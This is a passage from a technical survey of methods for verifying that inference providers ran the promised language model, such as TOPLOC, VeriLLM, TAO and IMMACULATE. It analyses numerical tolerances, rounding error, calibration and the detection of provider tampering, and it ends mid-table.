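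With 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients. TOPLOC treats each BF16 value as a 16-bit whole number and does the arithmetic with remainders, so every coefficient fits in two bytes. It also stores the divisor, which it picks so that each of the 128 positions has a different remainder. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262,000 bytes for the full hidden states.

Comparing exponents first avoids misleading mantissa differences. The BF16 number just below 2 has a mantissa of 127 and 2 has a mantissa of 0, the largest possible difference, even though the numbers are adjacent. However, such a pair counts as a mismatch despite the tiny error, so honest runs will always have a few mismatches.

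### Why large entries are more stable

An entry is usually large because its terms mostly reinforce each other. *M* is then not much bigger than the result, so the relative error stays small. Ong and colleagues tested this by comparing exponents from generation and re-run at the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The exponents differed in 0.5% of the 128 largest entries, compared with 8.5% of all 4,096 entries.

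The largest exponent differences came from cancellation, when one run gets an exact zero and the other a small remainder. About 16,000 of the 8.2 million exponents differed by 100 or more, and only six of these were in the larger half of the entries.

When only the 128 largest entries are kept, a rounding difference can change which ones are included, because the 128th and 129th largest may be nearly equal. In the worst honest run, 25 of the verifier's 128 positions were not among the prover's. The polynomial gives meaningless values at those positions, which probably accounts for most of the exponent mismatches in honest runs.

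Mantissa differences also grew moderately over the course of a reply, because each token uses stored data from earlier tokens that already contains errors. A verifier that checks long replies should therefore calibrate on long replies.

### TOPLOC's thresholds and test results

Ong and colleagues ran three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters in BF16. In the GPU tests, the models generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts. These tests covered every pairing of generating and checking hardware, using an A100, one RTX 4090 or two RTX 4090s for each role. A separate set of tests paired three attention implementations in the same way. The table compares the thresholds with the largest values from honest runs and the smallest values from dishonest ones.

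| | Exponent mismatches (of 128) | Mean mantissa difference | Median mantissa difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 threshold | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst honest run, GPU tests | 20 | 6.30 | 4 |
| Worst honest run, attention tests | 28 | 4.64 | 3 |
| Altered prompt, closest case | 67 | not reported | not reported |
| Different model, closest case | 125 | not reported | not reported |

The first version of the paper gave the exponent threshold as 90, apparently allowing 90 mismatches, but the code requires at least 90 of the 128 exponents to match. Sample output in *toploc experiments*, the program behind the paper's tests, shows a run with 100 matches passing and a run with 0 failing. The later version states the rule correctly, allowing at most 38 mismatches. A verifier that allowed 90 would have accepted some replies to two of the three altered prompts.

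Each of the three altered prompts contained a hidden instruction. The replies had at least 95 mismatches when the instruction was to advertise a vitamin supplement, at least 74 when it was to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, and at least 67 when it was to praise tacos. When the prover used a different model, almost no exponents matched.

TOPLOC passed all the honest runs and failed all the dishonest ones. But any exponent threshold from 28 to 66 would have given the same result, so these tests are little evidence of how well TOPLOC detects fraud that changes the activations less.

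The thresholds also came from the same error statistics that the tests report, so no configuration was left out to check them. The attention tests suggest that this is risky. The threshold of 38 is about 36% above the worst honest value of 28. With only the GPU tests, the same margin above their worst value of 20 would have given a threshold of 27, and the verifier would have rejected the honest run with 28 mismatches. Both parties used the same attention program in that run, so the mismatches probably came from checking in prefill what the prover had generated in decode.

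### Checking one precision against another

A BF16 run fails an FP32 check, but the opposite pairing passes. When the prover used FP32 and the verifier BF16, the worst run had 14 exponent mismatches and a mean mantissa difference of 4.38, well within the BF16 thresholds. The verifier shortened the FP32 mantissas to seven bits before comparing, so the remaining difference was mostly the verifier's own BF16 error.

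For FP32 checks, the thresholds are 8 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 256 and a median of 128. The mantissa thresholds can be higher than those for BF16 because FP32 steps are much smaller. The mean difference reached 180 in honest FP32 runs, but was at least 27,892 when the prover used BF16 instead. That is less than half a BF16 step but over a hundred times the threshold. Checking exponents alone would not have caught every switch to BF16, because at least one of these runs had no exponent mismatches.

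This asymmetry does little harm when the prover wants to save money, since FP32 costs more than BF16. But a verifier that has been promised FP32 must re-run the computation in FP32.

### What TOPLOC can miss

A one-step mantissa difference in BF16 is a relative error of 0.4% to 0.8%, so the median threshold of eight steps allows typical errors of 3% or more. In the documentation for their software library, Ong and colleagues multiply some test activations by 1.01. All the exponents still match and the mean mantissa differences are between 1 and 2, so the BF16 thresholds would accept the change. By the same arithmetic, the thresholds would usually accept a 3% change too.

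That is about the size of the shift Cankaya measured after a CUDA update, so the tolerance isn't unreasonable for a verifier that permits many software versions. But it could also let small changes to the model go undetected. Ong and colleagues say that minor changes to the prompt and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect than the changes they tested.

FP8 is a harder case than the FP32 switch. Preliminary tests distinguished FP8 from BF16 only by a small margin, and the method might work reliably only if both parties use the same device and attention program. The paper suggests using the verifier's own run to predict how unstable each reply will be, then setting a separate threshold for each one. It does not test compression of stored attention data.

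Some prompts are also numerically unstable. A customer who wants a refund or wants to harm a competitor could search for prompts that cause heavy cancellation early in the calculation, so that the errors spread through a long reply and an honest provider fails the check. A verifier can limit this risk by choosing the prompts itself or by repeating the job on a second trusted configuration. If two honest runs also differ by more than the threshold, the failure is not evidence of fraud.

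Karvonen and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for using one threshold for all models, which they say fails to detect small deviations such as compressed weights. The problem is mainly the threshold, since TOPLOC's comparison did detect 4-bit compression when they used it as a continuous score. Their own method, which compresses activations with random projections (described two sections below), performed about as well with 25% to 75% less data.

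A threshold calibrated for one model and a narrow set of configurations should therefore catch more tampering than the published one. This approach would require the kind of calibration set described earlier and new thresholds for every model.

### TOPLOC in use

Prime Intellect, the company where most of TOPLOC's designers work, has used the scheme to check volunteers' machines. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe training a 32-billion-parameter model on replies that volunteers generated on their own GPUs. The volunteers ran the model in BF16 and recorded the last hidden states every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. They say TOPLOC reliably detects compressed models, a claim that goes beyond the original paper's tests and conflicts with Karvonen and colleagues' criticism. Their description of the scheme includes no new thresholds.

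A second version of TOPLOC handles models split between several machines. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the verifier first checks only the final output. If that check fails, it replays the work stage by stage, finds the first machine whose results don't match and withholds its reward. This version also checks how the prover picked its tokens, because activations can't show whether a smaller model wrote the text.

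Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) gave the results a few weeks later. It reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties across 4 million replies from 1,253 GPUs, and says that checking took on average 25 times fewer resources than repeating the work. The announcement doesn't explain how the company established that the penalized machines were honest. It also gives no figure for missed fraud, which matters because a very loose tolerance would produce equally few false accusations. Neither announcement changes the activation thresholds.

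### VeriLLM's test on hidden states

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, compare exponents and mantissas too, but they don't restrict the test to the largest entries. VeriLLM is a scheme for networks of independently owned computers, in which several verifiers check each job and report to a blockchain. Each verifier computes four figures:

- *P*_e is the share of entries whose exponents differ.
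- *P*_m is the share of those mismatched entries whose mantissas differ by a large amount.
- *P*_w is the share of entries with matching exponents whose mantissas differ by only a small amount.
- *e* is the mean of the signed differences.

The run passes the verifier's main check if *P*_e is below 0.05, *P*_m is above 0.75, *P*_w is above 0.80 and *e* is between -0.01 and 0.01. The smaller check on the blockchain uses looser limits of 0.08, 0.70, 0.75 and ±0.02, respectively.

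Large mantissa differences are required among the mismatched entries because an honest mismatch often comes from two neighbouring numbers on either side of a power of two, such as 2 and the number just below it, whose mantissas are far apart. If the exponents differ and the mantissas are similar, one value is at least roughly double the other, which rounding is less likely to cause. TOPLOC counts both cases as the same kind of mismatch.

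The signed mean measures bias rather than size, because positive and negative errors cancel. In the earlier example it is 0 for run A and 0.5 for run B. A prover that knew the rule could make its changes cancel too, and would then have to pass only the other three tests.

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an RTX 5090 and compared 256 entries. 3.5% of the exponents differed. When the RTX 5090 ran a compressed version of the model instead, 16.4% differed, so the 5% limit separates the two cases.

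The shares are less reliable when they are calculated from few entries. In an honest comparison of 64 entries, three exponents differed, and two of those three entries had large mantissa differences. That makes *P*_m 67%, which is below both the main limit and the blockchain limit, so the rule would reject an honest run. The verifier could avoid this by applying the *P*_m test only when there are enough mismatches for a meaningful share.

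With the main limits, the test rejected 1.9% of honest runs and caught 99.8% of dishonest ones. Changing only the limit on *P*_e shows the trade-off between these two rates.

| Limit on *P*_e | False accusations | Missed fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.41% |

Doubling the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 removes only about a quarter of the false accusations, so most of these must come from the other three tests. The fraud figures cover both compressed models and verifiers that skipped the calculation and made up their numbers. Such verifiers are easy to catch, so the detection rate for compressed models alone may be lower than 99.8%.

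A false accusation rate of 1.9% is high for a scheme that takes money from participants who fail. If errors were independent, an honest provider that faced 100 checks would have an 85% chance of failing at least one. VeriLLM reduces the harm by letting several verifiers vote and by allowing a rejected provider to appeal to a larger group. But voting helps only if the verifiers' errors differ. Verifiers with identical machines will usually get identical numbers, and if the provider's machine differs from theirs, they will all reject the provider.

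## Tolerances for each operator and layer

TOPLOC and VeriLLM each apply one set of limits to one set of hidden states. But a language model contains thousands of operators, and honest runs differ much more at some of them than at others. A tolerance wide enough for the noisiest operator is too loose to catch some tampering at the least noisy one. A verifier that can see the intermediate results can avoid this by setting a separate tolerance for each operator.

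### Why some operators are noisier than others

An operator that only copies or rearranges numbers creates no rounding error, and adding two lists rounds each entry once. Matrix products create more error because each entry is a sum of many terms. An attention score is often a sum of 128 products, while other matrix products in the same layer sum 4,096 terms or more. For the same *M*, the worst-case error of a 4,096-term sum is about 32 times that of a 128-term sum.

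However, a bound based on the number of terms can overstate the error. Softmax sums one exponential per token, so a long document could have a million terms. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, consider a case in which about a hundred of these terms matter and the rest are too small to change an FP32 total. If a large term comes early in the sum, the relative error is at most about 140*u*, compared with the bound of about a million *u* from counting every term.

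Honest absolute error also depends on the size of the inputs, because larger numbers have larger rounding steps. Large language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest, usually in the same hidden dimensions for every token. The error can therefore vary greatly even within one hidden state.

The cancellation described earlier also happens in the residual stream, the list of activations to which each block adds its output. If a later block cancels most of a large entry, the entry's earlier rounding error remains.

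Some operators also magnify errors already in their inputs, and how much they do so depends on the input values. If two tokens have equal attention scores, softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. When both scores are 1 and one of them rises by a BF16 step, the weights become 0.502 and 0.498. When both scores are 100, a BF16 step is 0.5, and the weights become 0.62 and 0.38. If the scores are 100 and 90, the first token already has almost all the weight, and raising the second score by 0.5 changes the weights by only about 0.00003.

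### Dividing by a small standard deviation

Normalisation can magnify errors even more. LayerNorm, a common version, subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation. For example, the list (10.125, 9.875, 10.125, 9.875) has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, -1, 1, -1).

If an earlier rounding difference raises the first entry by one BF16 step, to 10.1875 (a 0.6% change), the mean becomes 10.016 and the standard deviation 0.142. The output is then about (1.21, -0.99, 0.77, -0.99), so two of the four values have changed by more than 20%.

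The small standard deviation is the cause. The list (20, 0, 20, 0) also has a mean of 10, but its standard deviation is 10. Raising its first entry by one BF16 step, to 20.125, changes the outputs by only about 0.006.

LayerNorm's own rounding errors grow in the same way. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, shows that they are at most proportional to *u*, to the L2 norm of the input, and to the factor

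(*ε* + 2*σ*²)/(*σ*² + *ε*)^(3/2),

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *ε* is a small constant that programs add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. When *σ*² is much larger than *ε*, the factor is about 2/*σ*, so halving the standard deviation doubles it. As *σ* approaches zero, the factor approaches 1/√*ε*, or about 316 if *ε* is 0.00001.

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In the first example, RMSNorm would change the outputs by less than 0.005. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that the rounding error RMSNorm itself introduces is always small relative to each output, which isn't true of LayerNorm.

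RMSNorm can still magnify inherited errors more than LayerNorm does. For example, suppose a list of 4,096 numbers has one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 1/64. If errors are measured relative to the largest entry, RMSNorm can magnify an input error about 32 times, and LayerNorm only about twice. A tolerance set for one kind of normalisation may therefore be wrong for the other.

### Created and inherited error

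An operator creates some discrepancy by rounding its own results and inherits the rest from earlier operators. For small errors,

*E*_out ≤ *C* + *G* × *E*_in,

where *E*_in is the discrepancy in the inputs, *G* is the most the operator can magnify it, and *C* is the discrepancy the operator creates.

In the LayerNorm example, inputs that differ by one BF16 step lead to outputs that differ by up to 0.23. When both runs start from the same inputs, with arithmetic in FP32 and outputs stored in BF16, the outputs should differ by at most about 0.008, so the verifier can use a tolerance about 30 times tighter. The tighter tolerance would catch a prover that shrank every output by 5%, which the looser one would miss.

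Inherited error can keep growing through the network. In Baek's bound, each later layer *k* multiplies an error by up to 1 + *ρ*_k, where *ρ*_k measures how strongly that layer's output responds to its input. If *ρ*_k is 0.1 in every layer of a 36-layer network, an error from the first layer can grow 28-fold by the end.

This theory is hard to turn into a tolerance. Baek used it to estimate how far BF16 and FP16 runs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would differ from FP32 runs. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.37 with the measured differences, compared with 0.21 when they left out the effect of later layers. Such estimates may help a verifier choose which layers to examine, but they're too weak to support an accusation. Budzinskiy and colleagues derived a worst-case bound for whole networks, but they call it "practically vacuous" for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the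 model.

A verifier can remove the inherited part by re-running an operator on the inputs the prover recorded. *E*_in is then zero, so the tolerance has to cover only *C*, which doesn't build up from layer to layer.

The prover could lie about those inputs, so the verifier must also check that they match the outputs it accepted from earlier operators. Storing every intermediate result would take a lot of memory. TAO, the dispute-settling scheme mentioned earlier, requires intermediate results only when someone challenges an answer.

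### Percentile thresholds from four GPU types

TAO is designed for models whose weights are public. It first converts the model into a graph of PyTorch operators, and the models in its tests had between 1,000 and 5,000. The model's owner then calibrates a set of thresholds for each operator:

1. Run the model on 50 inputs on each of four GPU types: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100.
2. For every operator, input and pair of GPUs, calculate the absolute and relative error of each output entry.
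3. Find the 1st, 5th, 10th and so on up to the 95th percentile of those errors, then the 99th and the 100th (the maximum).
4. For each percentile, take the largest value over all GPU pairs and inputs.
5. Multiply it by a safety factor of 3.

Four GPU types make six pairs, so each threshold comes from 300 comparisons. Every operator has 44 thresholds, 22 percentiles for each of the two kinds of error, and a tensor must satisfy all of them. The scheme uses percentiles instead of a limit for each position because a tensor's shape can change with the input length.

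Checking the error at several percentiles can detect both concentrated and spread-out changes. Suppose an operator's thresholds for absolute error are 0.000003 at the median and 0.0003 at the maximum. A prover that changes one entry by 0.001 exceeds the maximum threshold, while one that changes every entry by 0.00002 stays far below that threshold but exceeds the median one. Checking the maximum also catches large changes to fewer than 1% of entries, which a test of the 99th percentile alone can miss.

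The owner publishes cryptographic commitments to the weights, the graph and the thresholds before any job starts, so neither side can change them during a dispute.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

After running a job, the prover posts a hash that covers the model, the input and the output, along with details such as the chip type and kernel versions. Verifiers have a fixed time to challenge the result. If nobody does, it becomes final.

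A verifier that re-runs the job and finds an output beyond the thresholds can open a dispute. The prover divides the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The verifier re-runs the slices and picks the first one whose outputs exceed the thresholds, which means it accepts all the earlier slices and the inputs to the one it picked. The prover then divides that slice, and the process repeats until only one operator is left.

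A dispute over a graph of 4,096 operators takes 12 rounds with two slices per round, or four rounds with eight. In tests on four models with two slices per round, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds, and the verifier did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. *TAO* recommends 8 to 12 slices, which reduces the number of rounds without making the commitments too large.

Both sides put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits money. The verifier might be dishonest too, so the scheme must check its claim that the last operator is wrong.

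### The two final tests

The prover and verifier agree on the final operator's inputs, and the verifier chooses between two tests of its output. If any output entry lies outside a theoretical rounding bound, the verifier asks for a check against that bound, and the prover must prove that every entry is within the bound of a reference calculation. If every entry is within the bound but the verifier still objects, a committee votes. Each member re-runs the operator and compares the prover's output with the empirical thresholds, and the majority decides.

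The theoretical test doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and it takes little computation because it covers only one operator. TAO has bounds for 36 common operators, built from the worst-case and probabilistic formulas derived earlier. Its bound for softmax shows how they work.

The program finds the largest score *m* and subtracts it from every score, which keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store. It then takes the exponentials, adds them up and divides each one by the total. The bound is derived by propagating the error through each step. In the table, *err*(*z*) is the error bound for *z*, and *γ̃* is the probabilistic bound for the sum with *λ* = 4. The last column uses scores of 20 and 19.

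| Step | Results | Error bound | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* = *x* - *m* | 0, -1 | *u*(\|*x*\| + \|*m*\|) | 40*u*, 39*u* |
| *e* = exp(*z*) | 1, 0.368 | *e* × *err*(*z*) + 2*ue* | 42*u*, 15*u* |
| *S* = sum of *e* | 1.368 | *γ̃S* + (1 + *γ̃*) × sum of *err*(*e*) | 63*u* |
| *y* = *e*/*S* | 0.731, 0.269 | *err*(*e*)/*S* + *e* × *err*(*S*)/*S*² + *uy* | 65*u*, 24*u* |

In the second row, the first term is the error from the subtraction, magnified by the exponential. The 2*ue* term covers the exponential function's own error. The last row combines the errors in *e* and *S* with one more rounding for the division. In FP32, the bound for the first weight is about 0.000004.

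Most of that comes from the first row, which is much looser than necessary. When the inputs are agreed, a correctly rounded subtraction has an error of at most *u*|*x* - *m*|, which is 0 for the first score and *u* for the second. Budzinskiy and colleagues cite a softmax bound that depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores, not on their size. Here it gives about 4*u* for the first weight, 15 times tighter than 65*u*.

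The rule for applying the theoretical bounds has the opposite problem. It allows the prover's result to differ from the reference by only one bound, but the reference is also computed in FP32, so two honest results can be two bounds apart, as explained earlier. This probably matters little in practice because the bounds for language models are much larger than real errors, but it would matter more if someone tightened the bounds.

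The empirical thresholds in the committee's test are also looser than necessary. The calibration runs the whole model on each GPU, so the errors it measures include those an operator inherits from earlier ones. The search should allow for inherited error, because the verifier may compare the outputs of long slices. But the committee starts from agreed inputs, so its thresholds need to allow only for the error the operator itself creates. A second calibration that gave every GPU the same inputs to each operator would produce tighter thresholds for the committee.

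### Measured errors and deliberate changes

The table compares TAO's measured differences between GPUs with its theoretical bounds. BERT-large and Qwen3-8B are transformer language models, and ResNet-152 is an image classifier.

| Model | Typical measured error | Typical theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 10^-6 or less | 10^-3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| ResNet-152 | about 10^-5 | about 10^-5, with some much larger |

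*TAO* reports empirical thresholds for transformers that are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds, even though the measured errors include inherited error and the theoretical bounds don't. The difference is much smaller for ResNet-152, so the advantage of calibration depends on the model.

The average error at each operator was usually between 10^-6 and 10^-5. It spiked at some operators but didn't grow steadily with depth. However, when Budzinskiy and colleagues compared FP32 and 64-bit runs of GPT-2 XL on 100 passages of text, the absolute error in the residual stream grew slowly but exponentially from block to block.

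The two results may be compatible. TAO averages the error over each operator's output and includes operators such as normalisation, which bring the numbers back to a standard size. Budzinskiy and colleagues tracked the largest error in the residual stream, where the activations can become very large. A verifier that checks the residual stream will therefore probably need a wider absolute tolerance in later layers, even if the average operator is no noisier there.

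The full procedure raised no false disputes on 1,000 honest inputs. The section on accusations explains how much a result like this can prove. The procedure requires fixed software settings, which slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

*TAO* also tested whether a prover could replace the model's top answer with a chosen alternative by making deliberate changes that stayed within the tolerance. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five groups of alternatives that ranged from close to the top answer to far behind it.

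| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, with a factor of 1, 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Worst-case bound | 30.6% | 0% | 9.1% |

For BERT-large, the worst-case bound let through 58.6% of tampering attempts in the group closest to the top answer, so it would be a poor defence on its own.

The zeros overstate how well the empirical thresholds protect against tampering. Even in the closest group for Qwen3-8B, the alternatives were on average about 18 logits behind the top answer, which is too far for rounding to close. With a factor of 3, the failed attempts in that group still narrowed the gap by about 2 logits on average. A 2-logit shift changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of about 7. In language models, the second-ranked token is often much closer than 18 logits to the first, so a prover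 might be able to change some words without exceeding any threshold.

### Weak points in the calibration

These figures all come from FP32 runs with TF32 turned off, but commercial services usually run language models in BF16 or lower precision. Scaling up the thresholds wouldn't be enough, because when both runs start from the same agreed inputs, most stored BF16 outputs match exactly and the rest differ by a whole BF16 rounding step.

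Suppose that in every calibration run, fewer than 1% of an operator's outputs differ. The 99th percentile of the differences is then zero, and so is a threshold set at three times that percentile. An honest chip on which 2% of the outputs differed would fail. The verifier could avoid this by adding a small constant to each threshold, such as one BF16 step, but a prover could then change every output by that amount and still pass.

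Four GPU types is also a small sample, and all four are NVIDIA products. Karvonen and colleagues point out that customers may want to compare providers whose software has no common implementation. A calibration on one software setup can't cover that case. *TAO* acknowledges that new chips, kernels or libraries could cause disputes between honest parties. It suggests approving families of configurations in advance and updating the thresholds when a new family appears.

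Another problem with using the maximum is that more calibration data can raise it but never lower it. By the 1/(*n* + 1) rule given earlier for new configurations, a new input has a 1 in 51 chance of producing a larger error than all 50 calibration inputs at a given operator and percentile. More calibration inputs would reduce that chance but probably raise the threshold, so the tolerance depends partly on how many inputs the owner tests.

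*TAO* presents evidence that 50 inputs are enough, but the evidence is about the running median across inputs, not the thresholds themselves. This median soon stabilizes for percentiles such as the 30th, 50th and 70th, but a median can be stable while the maximum is still rising. A better check would plot the thresholds against the number of inputs, especially the thresholds for the 99th and 100th percentiles.

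The safety factor of 3 was not derived from anything. The 1,000 honest inputs caused no disputes with a factor of 1 either, so that test is no reason to prefer 3. The extra room also helps attackers, since it let failed attempts narrow the gap by 2.05 logits instead of 0.77 in the closest group for Qwen3-8B. The owner could instead base the factor on the leave-one-out test described earlier, applied to each GPU type. Some operators might need a factor of 5 and others hardly any margin.

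Finally, the tightest test depends on a committee vote. Many dishonest changes will fall between the empirical thresholds and the looser theoretical bounds, where only the committee can reject them. TAO assumes that most committee members are honest. If 20% of the people available to serve are dishonest and vote together, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 5.8% of the time. A committee of 15 reduces that to 0.4% but triples the work.

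Payment can also bias the vote. In the scheme's random audits, committee members receive a fee if they clear the prover and a share of its forfeited deposit if they find it guilty. Unless the two amounts are about equal, members have a financial reason to prefer one verdict. Rival states would also have to find a majority that both sides trust.

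## Comparing logits and sampled tokens

TAO sets its tolerances from the inputs and outputs of individual operators, which a commercial provider may not record or want to reveal. A verifier may have only the text the model generated and perhaps the logits for each token.

### Replaying the prover's own tokens

Exact text matching is a poor test even when token changes are rare, because one changed token alters the rest of a reply. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, a 500-token reply has only an 8% chance of matching. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) regenerated a reply 128 times with the same program on the same card, and only 67 of the copies were identical.

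Counting how many tokens match after the first difference doesn't help separate rounding noise from tampering. Once one reply has "Queens" where the other has "New York", the two runs are continuing different texts, and their next tokens can differ for reasons unrelated to rounding. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changed tokens in BF16 were rare and usually occurred where the top candidates were nearly tied, with no measurable drift in the stored attention data before the first change.

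The remedy is teacher forcing, in which the verifier computes the logits at each position from the prompt and the prover's preceding tokens, even where its own model ranks another token higher. Both runs therefore have the same context at every position, and a disagreement affects only the position where it occurs. The verifier can compute all the logits in a single prefill pass.

The logits still won't match exactly, because prefill and decode can round differently. *Vosti* (2026) found that one of SGLang's attention programs even uses different numerical methods for the two.

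Karvonen and colleagues point out that teacher forcing also leaves a loophole. A prover could write any text, run the promised model on it afterwards, and hand over genuine logits. The logits would pass even though the model did not generate the text. A complete check must also test whether the tokens are consistent with sampling from those logits.

### The logit distance distribution

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a logit test for companies that keep their weights secret. The company records its logits while it answers and sends the customer a hash of them. If the customer turns out to be an auditor, the company must run an FP32 version of the model on the same tokens inside a protected area of a processor. The auditor learns how far the recorded logits are from the FP32 ones without seeing the weights.

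Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's choice, so it makes sense to convert the logits to probabilities first. If the two runs give token *i* the probabilities *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, the total variation distance is

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ|*p*ᵢ - *q*ᵢ|,

and the KL divergence is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Suppose *p* is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and *q* is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The total variation distance is 0.05, so 5% of the probability has moved from one token to another. The KL divergence is about 0.006. KL gives more weight to tokens whose probability is close to zero in the second run. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, it adds only 0.005 to the total variation distance but 0.09 to the KL divergence.

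The logit distance distribution is the spread of these distances over all the steps of many replies, with both runs following the same earlier choices. Guo and colleagues split the difference at step *i* into two parts:

*ℓ*ᵢ - *ℓ*ᵢ* = Δᵢ + *η*ᵢ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ holds the recorded logits and *ℓ*ᵢ* the FP32 ones. Δᵢ comes from using different weights and *η*ᵢ from rounding. A smaller model has different weights and systematically prefers different tokens, so it shifts the whole distribution towards larger distances. Lower precision leaves Δᵢ at zero in this account and increases the variance of *η*ᵢ, which broadens the distribution.

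Broadening shows up most clearly in the tail. If the errors follow a normal distribution and their spread doubles, the share beyond three of the original standard deviations rises from 0.3% to 13%. Shifting and broadening are harder to separate in practice than in the algebra. Total variation distance can't be negative, so a wider spread of logit errors also raises its average. A provider that stores its weights in FP8 rounds them once and uses the same altered weights for every request, so the rounding produces a small Δᵢ.

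The experiments used 1,500 questions on maths and general knowledge. The table gives the share of steps with a total variation distance above 0.1. The smaller models were LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

| Claimed model | Type | Honest BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | dense | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
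| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | mixture of experts | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

FP8 raised the share by a factor of 28 to 240. The honest shares also differ by a factor of about 26 between models, so each model needs its own limit.

The auditor rejects a reply if the share of its steps with a distance above *t*₁ exceeds *t*₂. For each of many values of *t*₁, Guo and colleagues chose the highest *t*₂ that still caught 5% of FP8 replies in a set-up sample. They kept the pair with the lowest estimated rate of false accusations. On new questions, the rule caught 1.3% to 10.3% of FP8 replies and 42% to 99% of replies from smaller models. The low FP8 rates are deliberate, because the auditor can gather evidence over many requests and wants almost no false accusations on any one.

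They estimate that rate at below 1 in 100,000, but they had only a few thousand honest replies, none of which failed. They got the figure by fitting a curve to the largest honest scores and extending it past the data. All the honest runs also used the same set-up, a pair of RTX 6000 Pro cards. Since honest discrepancies cluster by configuration, a curve fitted to one cluster can't be relied on to predict scores in another.

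The effect of honest noise on token probabilities also depends on how predictable the text is. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two engines running the same weights and measured the gap in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 - *p*)), for each chosen token. A gap of 0.2 can lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.45, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.988. In a mixture-of-experts model, the typical gap in log-odds varied by less than a factor of two between confident and unconfident tokens, while the typical change in log-probability varied by a factor of about 320,000. A total variation limit calibrated on predictable text could therefore be too tight for open-ended writing, and log-odds may be a better scale for a tolerance that has to cover both.

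### When the runs choose different experts

A mixture-of-experts model makes a second kind of discrete choice. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. As with a near-tie between tokens, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert is chosen when scores are close, sending the token through different weights.

Yu and colleagues ran two older Qwen models on identical tokens in BF16, using both vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, and compared the log-probabilities. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.079 for the dense model and 0.336 for the mixture-of-experts model. Differences above 0.5 made up 0.003% of entries for the dense model and 9.9% for the mixture-of-experts model. In the latter, the two engines selected different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and selected the same experts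 in every layer at only 8% of positions.

Even at those positions, the standard deviation was 0.240, about three times the dense figure. Yu and colleagues suggest that different expert choices for earlier tokens may still affect the current one, but they can't isolate this effect with their data.

A verifier can reduce the discrepancy by replaying the recorded expert choices, as it does with the tokens. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced this method for training, where one program writes the replies and another learns from them. *Relax* (2026) reports that replaying the expert choices reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. IMMACULATE also replays them in the FP32 model, which probably helps explain why its honest mixture-of-experts runs look no worse than its dense ones.

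Replaying the choices without checking them would let a prover pick whichever experts suited it. Guo and colleagues measure the smallest total change to the router's scores needed to rank the recorded experts highest. If the scores are 5.0, 4.0, 3.9 and 1.0 and the prover used the first and third experts, the distance is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it used the first and fourth, the distance is 3.0.

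### Checking tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR needs only the tokens and the seed for the random numbers. It relies on Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM and many other engines use. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number *U*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and turns it into Gumbel noise,

*g*ᵢ = -ln(-ln *U*ᵢ).

Gumbel-max sampling adds *Tg*ᵢ to each token's logit, where *T* is the temperature (a higher temperature makes the choice more random) and *g*ᵢ is Gumbel noise generated from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with its softmax probability, but once the seed fixes the noise, the logits alone determine the pick.

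Let *t̂* be the token the verifier would have picked and *t*\* the prover's token. The score for that position is the margin

*δ* = (*ℓ*[*t̂*] + *Tg*[*t̂*]) - (*ℓ*[*t*\*] + *Tg*[*t*\*]),

using the verifier's logits *ℓ*. The margin is zero if the tokens match.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and *T* = 1.

| Token | Noise | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total | Prover's logit | Prover's total |
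|---|---|---|---|---|---|
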